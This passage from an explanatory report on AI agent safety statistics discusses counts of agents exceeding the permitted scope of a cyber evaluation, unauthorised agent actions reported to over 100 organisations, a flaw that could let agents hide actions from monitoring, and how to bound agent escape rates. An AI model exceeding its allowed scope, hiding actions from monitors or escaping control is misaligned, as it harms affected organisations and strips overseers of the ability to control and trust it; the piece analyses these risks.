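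Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope of one cyber evaluation. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. These counts alone don't show which lab's models were more likely to exceed their limits, because each lab's models may have had a different number of runs.

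The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity after July and by late October had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Some of the increase in reports must come from this review. Other incidents may have left no trace. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

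The change to offline training, like a software update, means the safety record has to start again. If OpenAI completed 10,000 independent runs without an escape and could be sure of detecting one, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate would be 0.03% per run. At that rate, a million runs could still include 300 escapes. Runs of the same model also aren't independent, because training can teach the model an escape method that works, which makes every later run more likely to use it.
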